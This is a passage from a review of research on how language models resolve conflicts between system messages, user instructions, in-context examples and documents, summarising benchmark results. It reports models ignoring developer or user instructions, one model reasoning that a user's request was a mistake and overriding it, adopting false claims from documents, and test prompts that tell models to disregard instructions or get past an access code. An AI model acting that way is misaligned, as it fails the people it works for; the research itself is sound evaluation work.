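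Both companies leave room for judgement in such cases. Under OpenAI's rules, a higher-priority instruction overrides a user's instruction that conflicts with its wording or its "implied intent", so the model has to infer that intent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It says Claude should respect a business's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

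Most benchmarks avoid this grey area by using system and user instructions that conflict under any interpretation. This makes errors easy to count, but it tests only the simplest cases the rule covers.

### Simple conflicts

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user sends, and the user asks for a Spanish translation. Each task has three versions. The reference version puts all the instructions in one user message, and the aligned version divides them between messages, both without conflict. The conflict version adds an incompatible request. The aligned version is a useful control because dividing the instructions between messages might itself make a model do worse.

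Across all nine tasks, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 in the reference version to 70.0 under conflict. The best open-weight model, Qwen-2 72B, fell from 87.6 to 47.8. These averages include four tasks that involve attacks or tools. The table averages only the other five, in which ordinary system and user messages conflict.

| Model | One message | Separate messages, no conflict | Separate messages, conflict |
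|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 86.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 83.3 | 82.4 | 57.4 |
| Mistral Large | 86.5 | 84.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.8 | 83.7 | 37.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.3 | 79.0 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.6 | 80.7 | 12.0 |

Dividing the instructions between messages lowered these models' average scores by 1 to 8 points, and adding a conflict lowered them by a further 24 to 69. Scores under conflict also varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o scored 99.7 when the task in the system message was to classify a text, but 38.3 when the task was to produce a longer output. A model's score on one kind of conflict is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

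Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, used simpler conflicts. They combined each of 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible constraints. One pair was "at least 10 sentences" and "fewer than 5 sentences". They tested each combination twice, swapping which constraint was in the system message and which was in the user message, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The table gives the share of responses that obeyed a constraint when it was alone and the share that obeyed the system message when the two conflicted. In the last column, the system message also stated that the model must always follow its constraint.

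| Model | Constraint alone | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Each constraint is in the system message half the time, so a model unaffected by the source of its instructions would follow the system message in about half of the responses that followed either message. Without the emphasis, the two GPT models were close to this level. The other four were far below it, so they followed the user's request more often. But the user's message also came last and contained the writing task, and either of these could explain the preference.

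The content of the constraints also affected which one the models followed. With both constraints in one user message, all six models tended to use lower-case letters rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave out a keyword rather than include it. They differed on the number of words, with Qwen 7B tending strongly towards short texts and Llama 8B towards long ones.

Geng and colleagues also rewrote the prompts to be longer and more detailed, as they might be in a real product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then followed the system message about twice as often, in 41.0% of responses, while GPT-4o's rate fell to 35.8%. This changed the models' ranking, though they still often failed to follow the system message.

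### What the system role adds

The 41 conflicts in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study cover more kinds of constraint, including tone, grammar, layout and language. All eight models they tested have open weights and could follow the constraints when there was no conflict. Under conflict, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10% (for Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%. These rates combine several wordings, including some in which the user tells the model to disregard its instructions, so the range might be narrower for plain requests.

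The System Authority Delta is the change in compliance when an instruction moves from the start of the user message to the system message. The models fall into three groups on this measure.

| Effect of moving the instruction to the system message | Models and change in compliance |
|---|---|
| The model follows it more often | Gemma-4-31B (+45 points), gpt-oss-20b (+20), Gemma-4-E4B (+19) |
| Little change | Gemma-3-27B (+2), Gemma-4-E2B (−3) |
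| The model follows it less often | Qwen2.5-7B (−15), Llama-3.3-70B (−26), Llama-3.1-8B (−29) |

In this test, a developer using the Llama or Qwen models would have got better results by putting the rule at the top of the user's message than in the system message, even though the system message is meant to give the developer's instructions priority.

Gemma-3-27B's input format has no separate system role, which explains its result. The software adds the system text to the user's message, so the model receives almost the same text in both conditions, and the difference between them should be close to zero. Developers can still label text as a system message in the software when using such a model, but the prompt doesn't mark that text as different from the user's message.

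The negative values are harder to interpret. The Llama and Qwen models may give the system role less weight, or they may be responding to the break between messages, which lowered compliance with the first instruction in Laddha and colleagues' tests. If the break has the same effect on Gemma-4-31B, the system role must add more than 45 points to overcome it.

Model size does not explain the groups. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect of the system role grows from the smallest model to the largest, but Llama-3.3-70B is larger than any of them and has a strongly negative score. Geng and colleagues also found mixed results. Llama 70B followed the system message somewhat more often than Llama 8B, but GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on average across all wordings.

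Stating outright that the system message takes priority makes some models follow it more often. gpt-oss-20b followed the system message 27 points more often when it was worded to take "absolute priority over any user input" than when it was worded plainly. The same change had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, so developers can't assume that firmer wording will make up for a model that gives the system role little weight.

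### Titles, expertise and majorities

People also use ordinary words to signal whose instruction counts, for example by mentioning that a request comes from the boss. Geng and colleagues compared these signals with the system role. They put two conflicting constraints in a single user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. In other versions, the sources were a *Nature* article and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. They swapped the attributions and the order so that neither the content of a constraint nor its position could explain the result.

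The table gives the preference ratio, which leaves out responses that followed neither constraint. A ratio of 50% means the signal had no overall effect.

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

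Geng and colleagues conclude that these social signals influence models more than message roles do. The three social signals have higher ratios than the system role in every row, but a signal's influence depends on how far its ratio is from 50% in either direction. Qwen 7B's ratio is about 36 points below 50% for the system role and only 4 points above it for the executive. For this model, an instruction's placement mattered more than the title of the person giving it, although the placement effect favoured the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the executive.

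The conclusion fits GPT-4o mini well, since its choices hardly depended on the message role and clearly depended on all three social signals. It also holds in a weaker form for majorities, the only signal that shifted all three models' choices in the intended direction. That effect may not come from majority support alone, because one of the phrases, "90% of surveyed experts", also appeals to expertise.

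These prompts also have no official right answer, unlike prompts in which a system message conflicts with the user's. Both constraints come from the user, and OpenAI's rules don't rank executives above interns. A user who reports what each of them wants probably expects the executive to prevail, but that is an inference from ordinary life. The test measures what models do by default when a user describes a dispute between other people.

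### When the two instructions are in different languages

If precedence depends only on an instruction's source, its language should make no difference. Moon and colleagues tested this with XIH-Bench, which has 78,894 prompts in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. The prompts cover conflicts between system and user, system and tool output, and user and tool output. In one type of task, the higher-priority instruction is to translate a passage and the lower-priority one is to answer a question about it.

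The 13 models did worst when system and user instructions conflicted. Their average Hierarchy Compliance Rate, the share of conflict-free performance they kept under conflict, was 45.2%. The rate was 56.1% when the system message conflicted with a tool's output and 60.9% when the user's message conflicted with a tool's output. The next table shows the system-user results by language. A higher figure means the models followed the system message more closely.

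| Language | When the system message is in this language | When the user's instruction is in this language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.6% | 44.3% |
| German | 47.1% | 46.2% |
| Chinese | 46.7% | 44.7% |
| French | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| Spanish | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Hindi | 41.8% | 46.3% |

System messages were most effective in English and least effective in Hindi. User instructions were also hardest to override in English and easiest in Hindi. Models followed the system message 52.4% of the time when it was in English and the user instruction was in Hindi, 45.9% when both were in English, and 41.0% when the system message was in Hindi and the user instruction was in English. A product tested only in English could therefore follow its system message less often once its developers translate that message into Hindi, even if the model understands the translation.

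The rates in the last column differ by only 2 points from lowest to highest. The user's language seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. In conflicts over answer format, the rate was 77.0% when the lower instruction was in Hindi and 66.3% when it was in English. Moon and colleagues report these figures for six of the models, with all three pairs of sources combined.

English does not have this advantage in every model. Qwen3-30B followed the higher instruction best when it was in Chinese, at 25.2%, compared with about 20% for each of the other languages. Mistral Small did best with German, at 40.6%, and Spanish, at 37.7%, followed by English at 36.5%. Qwen3-30B's maker advertises Chinese as a strength and Mistral Small's advertises European languages, so Moon and colleagues suggest that a model gives more weight to instructions in the languages it handles best. However, lower instructions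 in Chinese were only slightly harder than average for Qwen3-30B to override, so there is better evidence that a model follows higher instructions more often in its strong languages than that it has more difficulty overriding lower ones in those languages.

Models also complied more when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3.0 points, and 12 of the 13 models showed a gain. All 15 language pairs showed gains of between 2.2 and 4.0 points when averaged over both directions. Moon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a change of language helps a model keep the two instructions apart, much as a clearer label for each source might.

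Using different languages raised compliance by 6.2 points when a user's instruction conflicted with a tool's output, but by only about 1.6 points when the system message conflicted with the user's instruction. Writing the system message in an unusual language would therefore be a poor way to protect it, especially if the model gives that language little weight.

GPT-5 was almost unaffected, with an average rate above 95% for every language in either position. GPT-5-mini ranged from 84% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 56% to 71% and did best when the higher-priority instructions were in English. These averages combine all the tasks and pairs of sources, including attempts to get past an access code, so they don't measure only how a model treats system messages.

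These results suggest progress at OpenAI. Dividing GPT-4o's conflict score in IHEval by its reference score gives 76%, about 20 points below GPT-5's rate here. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks share only some of their material, but the difference is large. The low scores of models from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest later models handle simple conflicts.

### Whether models mention the conflict

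A user often can't see the system message, so someone who asks for three sentences and gets one may not know why. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should typically just ignore an instruction that a higher-level one overrides. Askell and colleagues instead want Claude to be open about leaving out part of a task, although it may keep its reasons to itself. They were writing mainly about borderline requests, but by the same principle Claude should tell the user that it is not writing three sentences.

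In IHEval, Zhang and colleagues accept a brief explanation but mark a response down if it asks for clarification. They argue that asking gives the two instructions equal priority. This is reasonable if the hierarchy already determines which instruction to follow, but it could penalise a model for asking a helpful question when the system message is ambiguous.

Models seldom comment on the conflict. In Geng and colleagues' plain conflicts, the share of responses that mentioned it ranged from 0.1% for Qwen 7B to 20.3% for Llama 70B. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of responses, Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2%, and the other six in 6.3% or less.

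Models often failed to resolve the conflict correctly even when they mentioned it. When Llama 70B mentioned a conflict, it followed the user in 37.7% of responses and the system message in only 30.7%. When GPT-4o did, it followed the user in just 0.7% of responses but satisfied neither instruction in about half. The system role had the largest effect on Gemma-4-31B, which mentioned the conflict in only 4.1% of responses, so a model can evidently give weight to the system role without commenting on the conflict.

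Models might not mention a conflict because they fail to detect it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues) examined this with conflicts inside a single user's request, where no ranking of sources applies and asking the user is usually the best response. The researchers wrote 100 detailed requests, averaging 139 words, and added requirements that contradicted earlier ones. In one request, an email had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

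The researchers first asked models whether each request contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o scored 84.9%. They then gave models the requests to carry out, without asking about conflicts, and had GPT-4o classify the responses. Its labels agreed with a human check in 98% of 400 cases.

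| Model | No mention of the conflict, 1–2 conflicts | No mention of the conflict, 5–6 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 97% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best at finding conflicts when asked, yet it almost never mentioned them while doing the task. An inability to recognise contradictions can't explain this, but the model may not check for them unless asked, so its silence doesn't show that it detected the conflict and withheld it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most likely to raise conflicts. With one or two conflicts, 36% of its responses asked for clarification and another 9% explained its own solution. With five or six, 83% asked for clarification.

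When models did not ask, the order of the requirements affected which one they met. GPT-4o satisfied the original requirement 44% of the time when the contradictory one came after it, and 65% of the time when it came before. This fits OpenAI's rule that later instructions replace earlier ones, but only loosely, since GPT-4o often failed to meet the later requirement. By contrast, the models tested by Laddha and colleagues usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in one message. Those prompts contained two short lines, whereas He and colleagues added a requirement to a long list, so the effect of order probably depends on the layout of the prompt.

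A general instruction to look for conflicts made models ask about them much more often, but it also led to needless questions. He et al. placed an instruction before each request telling the model to ask for clarification if it found a contradiction. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of conflicting requests, up from 1%, but also on 40% of requests that contained no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7% to 82% on conflicting requests and asked for clarification on 28% of the conflict-free ones.

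## Instructions and prior knowledge against examples in the prompt

A prompt can give a language model examples of a task as well as instructions. Suppose a prompt contains five product reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a sixth that is unlabelled. The model will usually add one of the two labels, because it learned in pretraining to predict how a text continues, and a list of labelled reviews continues with another label. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model learns the task from the prompt without retraining.

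The same tendency can work against an instruction. In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies also serve as examples. If they all break a rule the user set, the most likely continuation may be another reply that breaks it.

### Reversed labels

Early tests used examples that contradicted what a model had already learned about the meaning of words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Following the examples therefore meant giving a new review the opposite of its ordinary label. The researchers gave 16 examples of each label and scored the answers by the labels' ordinary meaning, so a model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score close to zero.

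The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that a different kind of extra training restored the ability to follow the examples.

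A low score in this test is not an error, because the prompt doesn't specify that the labels keep their usual meaning, and a user who supplies 32 reversed examples probably wants reversed labels.

Later studies disagree about how much small models can do. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot reverse their labels. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but the rate can't be anything else, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal. Other figures in the study show that reversed examples did have an effect. On one set of reviews, Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong label 7.5% of the time after eight correct examples and 52.6% of the time after eight reversed ones. The second figure is close to guessing, so the model had largely stopped following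 the original rule but had not learned the reversed one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn reversed labels when the task was about a text in the prompt.

Stronger models can learn unfamiliar rules if they get enough examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on mathematics with altered rules. GPT-5 scored 87.7% after 512 examples, compared with 83.7% when it received the rule in words and no examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.3% from the examples and 71.4% from the stated rule. Models failed mainly by inferring the wrong rule rather than by ignoring the examples.

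Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this process as an accumulation of evidence. Let *c* be the hypothesis that the examples show the wanted behaviour, *c*′ the hypothesis that the model should behave as usual, and *x* the examples. Then:

log odds of *c* after the examples = log [*p*(*c*) ÷ *p*(*c*′)] + log [*p*(*x* | *c*) ÷ *p*(*x* | *c*′)]

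The first term is the model's starting point and the second is the weight of the examples. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99 and each example doubles them. The probability of *c* is about 7% after three examples, 56% after seven and 91% after ten, so behaviour changes abruptly even though each example has the same weight. In real models later examples add less than earlier ones, but the curve is still S-shaped. Bigelow and colleagues fitted such a curve to Llama 3.1 8B in five tests where the examples showed an unusual personality, such as a narcissist's. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data not used in the fitting.

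### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used prompts whose examples fit more than one rule, as Warstadt and colleagues had done with training data. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews have the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews have the label 0, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or topic. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows which rule it has adopted.

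Both GPT-3 models tested had a strong bias towards using sentiment over topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that compare two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which had been trained on instructions, tended to use meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to get the models to use the feature they favoured less. Without any intervention, text-davinci-002 followed that feature 30.5% of the time on average. A written instruction raised this by 24.2 points. Replacing half of the examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule raised it by 21.1 points, so clearer examples did no better than a sentence of explanation. The effect varied widely between features. In natural language inference, an instruction to sort by genre (government documents or fiction) raised the rate from 28.7% to 70.7%, but an instruction to sort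 by word overlap lowered it from 39.2% to 35.4%.

Newer models still have this difficulty. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that models were less accurate when the examples fit several rules than when they fit only one, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), five solved examples barely changed which visual cue a model followed. For most cues, the models could describe the objects in the pictures but could not name the feature that separated right answers from wrong ones. Even when a model named the rule, it seldom applied it.

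### Scripted replies that break an instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, set an explicit instruction against a run of replies that break it. In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA", then asks questions such as who wrote *Anna Karenina*. Camassa and Shiller wrote the replies to these questions in advance, and every reply is "EU". After 1 to 50 of them, the user asks a new question, such as the atomic number of carbon, and the model produces its own answer. "USA" follows the instruction and "EU" follows the pattern. The instruction is in the user's first message, so the test does not measure the authority of system messages.

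Five of the instructions ask for a fixed output like this one. Another eight ask for a full response, such as translating each question into Russian after a run of French translations, or writing code in JavaScript after a run of Python. The test covers 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each. In the table, "reaches half" is the smallest tested number of scripted replies after which the model followed the instruction at most half the time.

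| Model | Fixed output: average | Reaches half | Full response: average | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
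| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, nine of the 13 models fell to half or below by the third scripted reply, four of them after the first. The averages overstate performance in long conversations because half of the tested lengths have eight scripted replies or fewer. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, averages 57% with full responses but is near zero after 50 replies.

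Camassa and Shiller call the change from following the instruction to following the pattern "universal", which is accurate only in the weak sense that every model made the change on at least some instructions. With fixed outputs, Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies. With full responses, its rate fell from 100% after one scripted reply to half or less after 22. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, switching to the pattern almost at once with fixed outputs but not until 43 replies with full responses. A developer could not predict either model's behaviour on one kind of instruction from its behaviour on the other.

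General ability does not predict the rates well either. With fixed outputs, the rates had no significant correlation with scores on a graduate-level science test or a test of instruction following. With full responses, both correlations were positive, but 13 models are too few to establish them.

Post-training did make a difference to OLMo 3.1 32B, which Camassa and Shiller tested at three stages. After one scripted full response, the version trained only on example conversations followed the instruction 30% of the time. A version trained further on pairs of better and worse responses followed it 94% of the time, but this too fell to half the time after three replies. A final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement.

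### Single words and varied replies

Most models resisted longer when the instruction called for a full response. This could be because they had to process each question's content, or because the replies differed from one another. Camassa and Shiller separated the two explanations with three more instructions. One tells the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies all read "economics". This requires attention to the question but only a one-word answer. The other two tell the model to ignore the question and write one to three sentences on a random topic. In one, the instruction asks for an animal and the scripted replies are about geography; in the other, the subjects are swapped.

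| Model | Fixed output | One-word classification | Random facts, two versions | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 20% | 40% and 42% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 17% | 79% and 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 93% | 51% and 73% | 70% |

Gemma and GPT-5.2 gave similar results with one-word classifications and fixed outputs, and they resisted the examples at least as well with random facts as with full responses. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety helps models follow the instruction, perhaps because a string of identical words is easy to copy. But Llama 3.3 70B did worse with varied replies than with single words, so the conclusion rests on two models. The random facts are also longer than the one-word answers, so the test cannot separate the effect of variety from that of length.

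### Instructions that fit a model's values

Four of the fixed outputs form two opposing pairs. In one pair, the instruction is to say "I love being helpful" and the pattern is "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. The other pair uses the statements that the earth is round and that it is flat. On average, models followed the instruction 32% of the time when it was to give the helpful statement and 18% when it was to give the unhelpful one. They followed it 33% of the time when it was to give the true statement and 23% when it was to give the false one.

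Claude Opus 4.6 alone accounts for about half of this average gap. It followed the instruction 87% of the time when the instruction fitted its trained values or the facts, and 6% when it did not, a difference of 81 points. Camassa and Shiller read this as stronger adherence to agreeable instructions. The direction swap suggests a simpler description, in which Opus seems to have chosen mainly by content, with little regard for which cue supplied it. It said the helpful or true thing 87% of the time when the instruction called for it, and perhaps as much as 94% of the time when only the pattern did.

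This preference nearly disappeared in longer responses. When the instruction was to express a liking or a dislike for being helpful in each answer, the gap for Opus was 1 point. Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points *more* often than the instruction to express liking.

### Reasoning and self-prediction

Letting a model reason before it answers helped a great deal in the two models Camassa and Shiller tried it on, though neither reached 100%. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.2's score rose from 17% to 64% with fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% with full responses. (Their main results give 10% rather than 17% for fixed outputs without reasoning, but the gain is large either way.) Hermes-4 70B's score rose from 2% to 68% with fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% with full responses.

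Hermes-4's written reasoning shows two kinds of failure. After 43 French translations, the reasoning acknowledged that the user had asked for Russian but concluded that the request must have been a mistake, and the model answered in French. In a conversation with eight "EU" replies, the reasoning identified them as errors and included a plan to answer "USA", but the model then wrote "EU".

Camassa and Shiller also asked models to predict, just before the last question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions, which cover only fixed outputs, were right 83.5% of the time. This is little evidence of self-knowledge, because always guessing each model's more common behaviour would have been right 83.4% of the time. The task was easy for models that nearly always followed the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B, however, predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8%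 of trials but did so in 93.1%.

Asking the models to predict their behaviour also changed that behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time without the question and 14% with it, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%. Since the prediction stays in the conversation, it may turn out correct partly because the model keeps to what it has just written.

### Whether following the pattern is always a failure

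Under OpenAI's rules for its models, the model should follow the instruction over the scripted replies. Assistant messages have no authority, and developers may insert ones that the model never wrote. But under the same rules, an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects it is "mistaken", and people sometimes change their minds without saying so. Someone who asks for Russian, receives 43 French translations and keeps sending questions may be content with French. Hermes-4 drew that inference, and a human assistant might have too.

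The user's apparent acceptance of the contrary replies is a poor explanation for most of the results, though. Four models' compliance fell to half or below after a single contrary reply, before the user had much chance to object. Camassa and Shiller also ran a version in which the user tells the model that the replies are scripted and that it should still follow the instruction once the scripting stops, so the user's silence doesn't imply consent. Five of six models followed the "USA" instruction more often in this version, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only rose from 7% to 11%, and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from repeating the instruction in the explanation. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise in a smaller sample, but a drop of that size over several conversation lengths is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

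Later text can weaken an instruction even when it doesn't include a reply that the user accepts. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, made the model prefer the usual word again. The added sentence had little effect without the instruction.

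A model that grades a series of unrelated items should judge each on its merits, even if the prompt doesn't tell it to ignore earlier answers. *AMEL* (2026) found that a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts pushed the next verdict in the same direction in 10 of 12 models. The effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and was as strong after 5 turns as after 50.

A tester could separate acceptance from copying by varying how the user responds to the first French translation. In one version the user says that French is fine, in another they repeat the request for Russian, and in a third they just ask the next question. A model that switches to French only after the user approves it is responding to the user, while one that switches in all three versions is continuing the pattern. Models already handle explicit changes of mind well. When a user in IHEval replaced one formatting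 request with another in mid-conversation, Zhang and colleagues found that scores stayed within 2 points of those for a single message.

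## Competing claims about facts

A conflict between factual claims, unlike one between instructions, usually has a true answer, whatever the user or developer prefers. For example, a user might paste a drug leaflet into a prompt and ask for the maximum daily dose, when the leaflet's figure is ten times too high. The model may have learned the right figure in training, but the prompt doesn't indicate whether to trust the leaflet. In conflicts like this, the false claim may come from a document that contradicts what the model learned, from one of two sources that contradict each other, or from a bare statement that some authority chose a different answer.

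Repeating a false claim is sometimes correct. If a drug leaflet gives a wrong figure, a user who asks what the leaflet says wants that figure, unless they are about to take the drug and need the true one.

### A document against what the model learned

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early large test, put 1,294 questions to six models, first alone and then with a document that contained an answer. The questions covered drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. The researchers altered the answer in the document by graded amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names at three levels. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

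When the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the model had been wrong and the document was right, both did so about 90% of the time. The second condition is an important control because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly in the first.

Models adopted the document's answer less often when it was further from the truth and when they had been surer of their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model had assigned to its first answer, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

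Newer models defer more readily to a short claim. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first version, a false sentence came before each question, such as one naming John Farrow, a film director who died decades before the series was made, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. In a second version, the model answered first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. In a third, which used 100 questions, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

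| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |

The last column is based on all 100 responses. Jeripity Venkata's summary gives higher figures, from 6% to 71%, apparently because it leaves out responses that gave neither the false answer nor the model's usual one.

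Not knowing the right answers doesn't explain the models' deference to the false sentence, although they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without it. In another version, a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer had been right and 98.3% of the time when it had been wrong.

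Wu and colleagues found that the link between certainty and resistance was clearest when the model had answered in an earlier turn. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its answer 95.3% of the time on the most obscure subjects and 71.7% on the best known. When the false sentence came before the question instead, every model except Llama followed it at least 94% of the time, however well known the subject was.

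Following the document is therefore a default in the sense used here, and a short instruction reversed it in Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The instruction also made Llama and DeepSeek follow the document less often, but DeepSeek still gave the false answer to most questions.

### When the document is in another language

A model can know a fact in one language and not in another. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 52.7% of a set of factual questions in English, but only 26.1% of the same questions in Bengali. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, studied what this means for conflicts between memory and documents. Their framework, CLEAR, covers Afrikaans, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Icelandic, Japanese, Swahili and Turkish. It uses 898 questions whose answer is a name and 1,000 true-or-false questions that require some reasoning, each translated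 into all ten languages. Six models took four tests:

- **No document.** The model answers each question three times in each language, and its most frequent answer counts as its memory.
- **One document in the language of the question.** The document contradicts the model's memory.
- **One document in a different language.** The model still has to answer in the language of the question.
- **Two documents in different languages.** The documents contradict each other, and the question is in the language of one of them.

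The *stubborn rate* is the share of right answers that a model keeps when the document is false. The *persuasion rate* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when the document is true. When the question and document were in the same language, the stubborn rate averaged 13.4% for names and 28.4% for true-or-false questions, and the persuasion rate was above 80% for both.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hold on to knowledge more strongly when it is part of a chain of reasoning. The question format could explain some of the gap, because a model that answers erratically will often give its original answer by chance when there are only two options. The prompts also told the models to answer from the document, so a model that kept a right answer was disobeying them. The stubborn rate is therefore weak evidence of what models do by default.

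When the document was in a different language, how well it persuaded the model depended on the task. For true-or-false questions, Zhao and colleagues found that documents in languages with plenty of training text corrected the most errors. For names, documents in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali did poorly, while those in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans did well, even though these languages have far less training text. The researchers attribute this to script, since most of the names come from languages that use the Latin alphabet.

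Chinese documents were effective when the question was also in Chinese. A true document then corrected 83.0% of wrong names, compared with 77.7% when both were in Swahili. The models seem to have trouble carrying a name from one script to another. A model given a name in Chinese characters must work out its German spelling before it can answer in German, but it can answer "true" or "false" without this step. Some of the apparent resistance to Chinese evidence may therefore be faulty transliteration. Bengali also fits poorly with the explanation based on training text. Zhao and colleagues group it with the well-resourced languages, but five of the six models got fewer of the names right in Bengali than in any other language.

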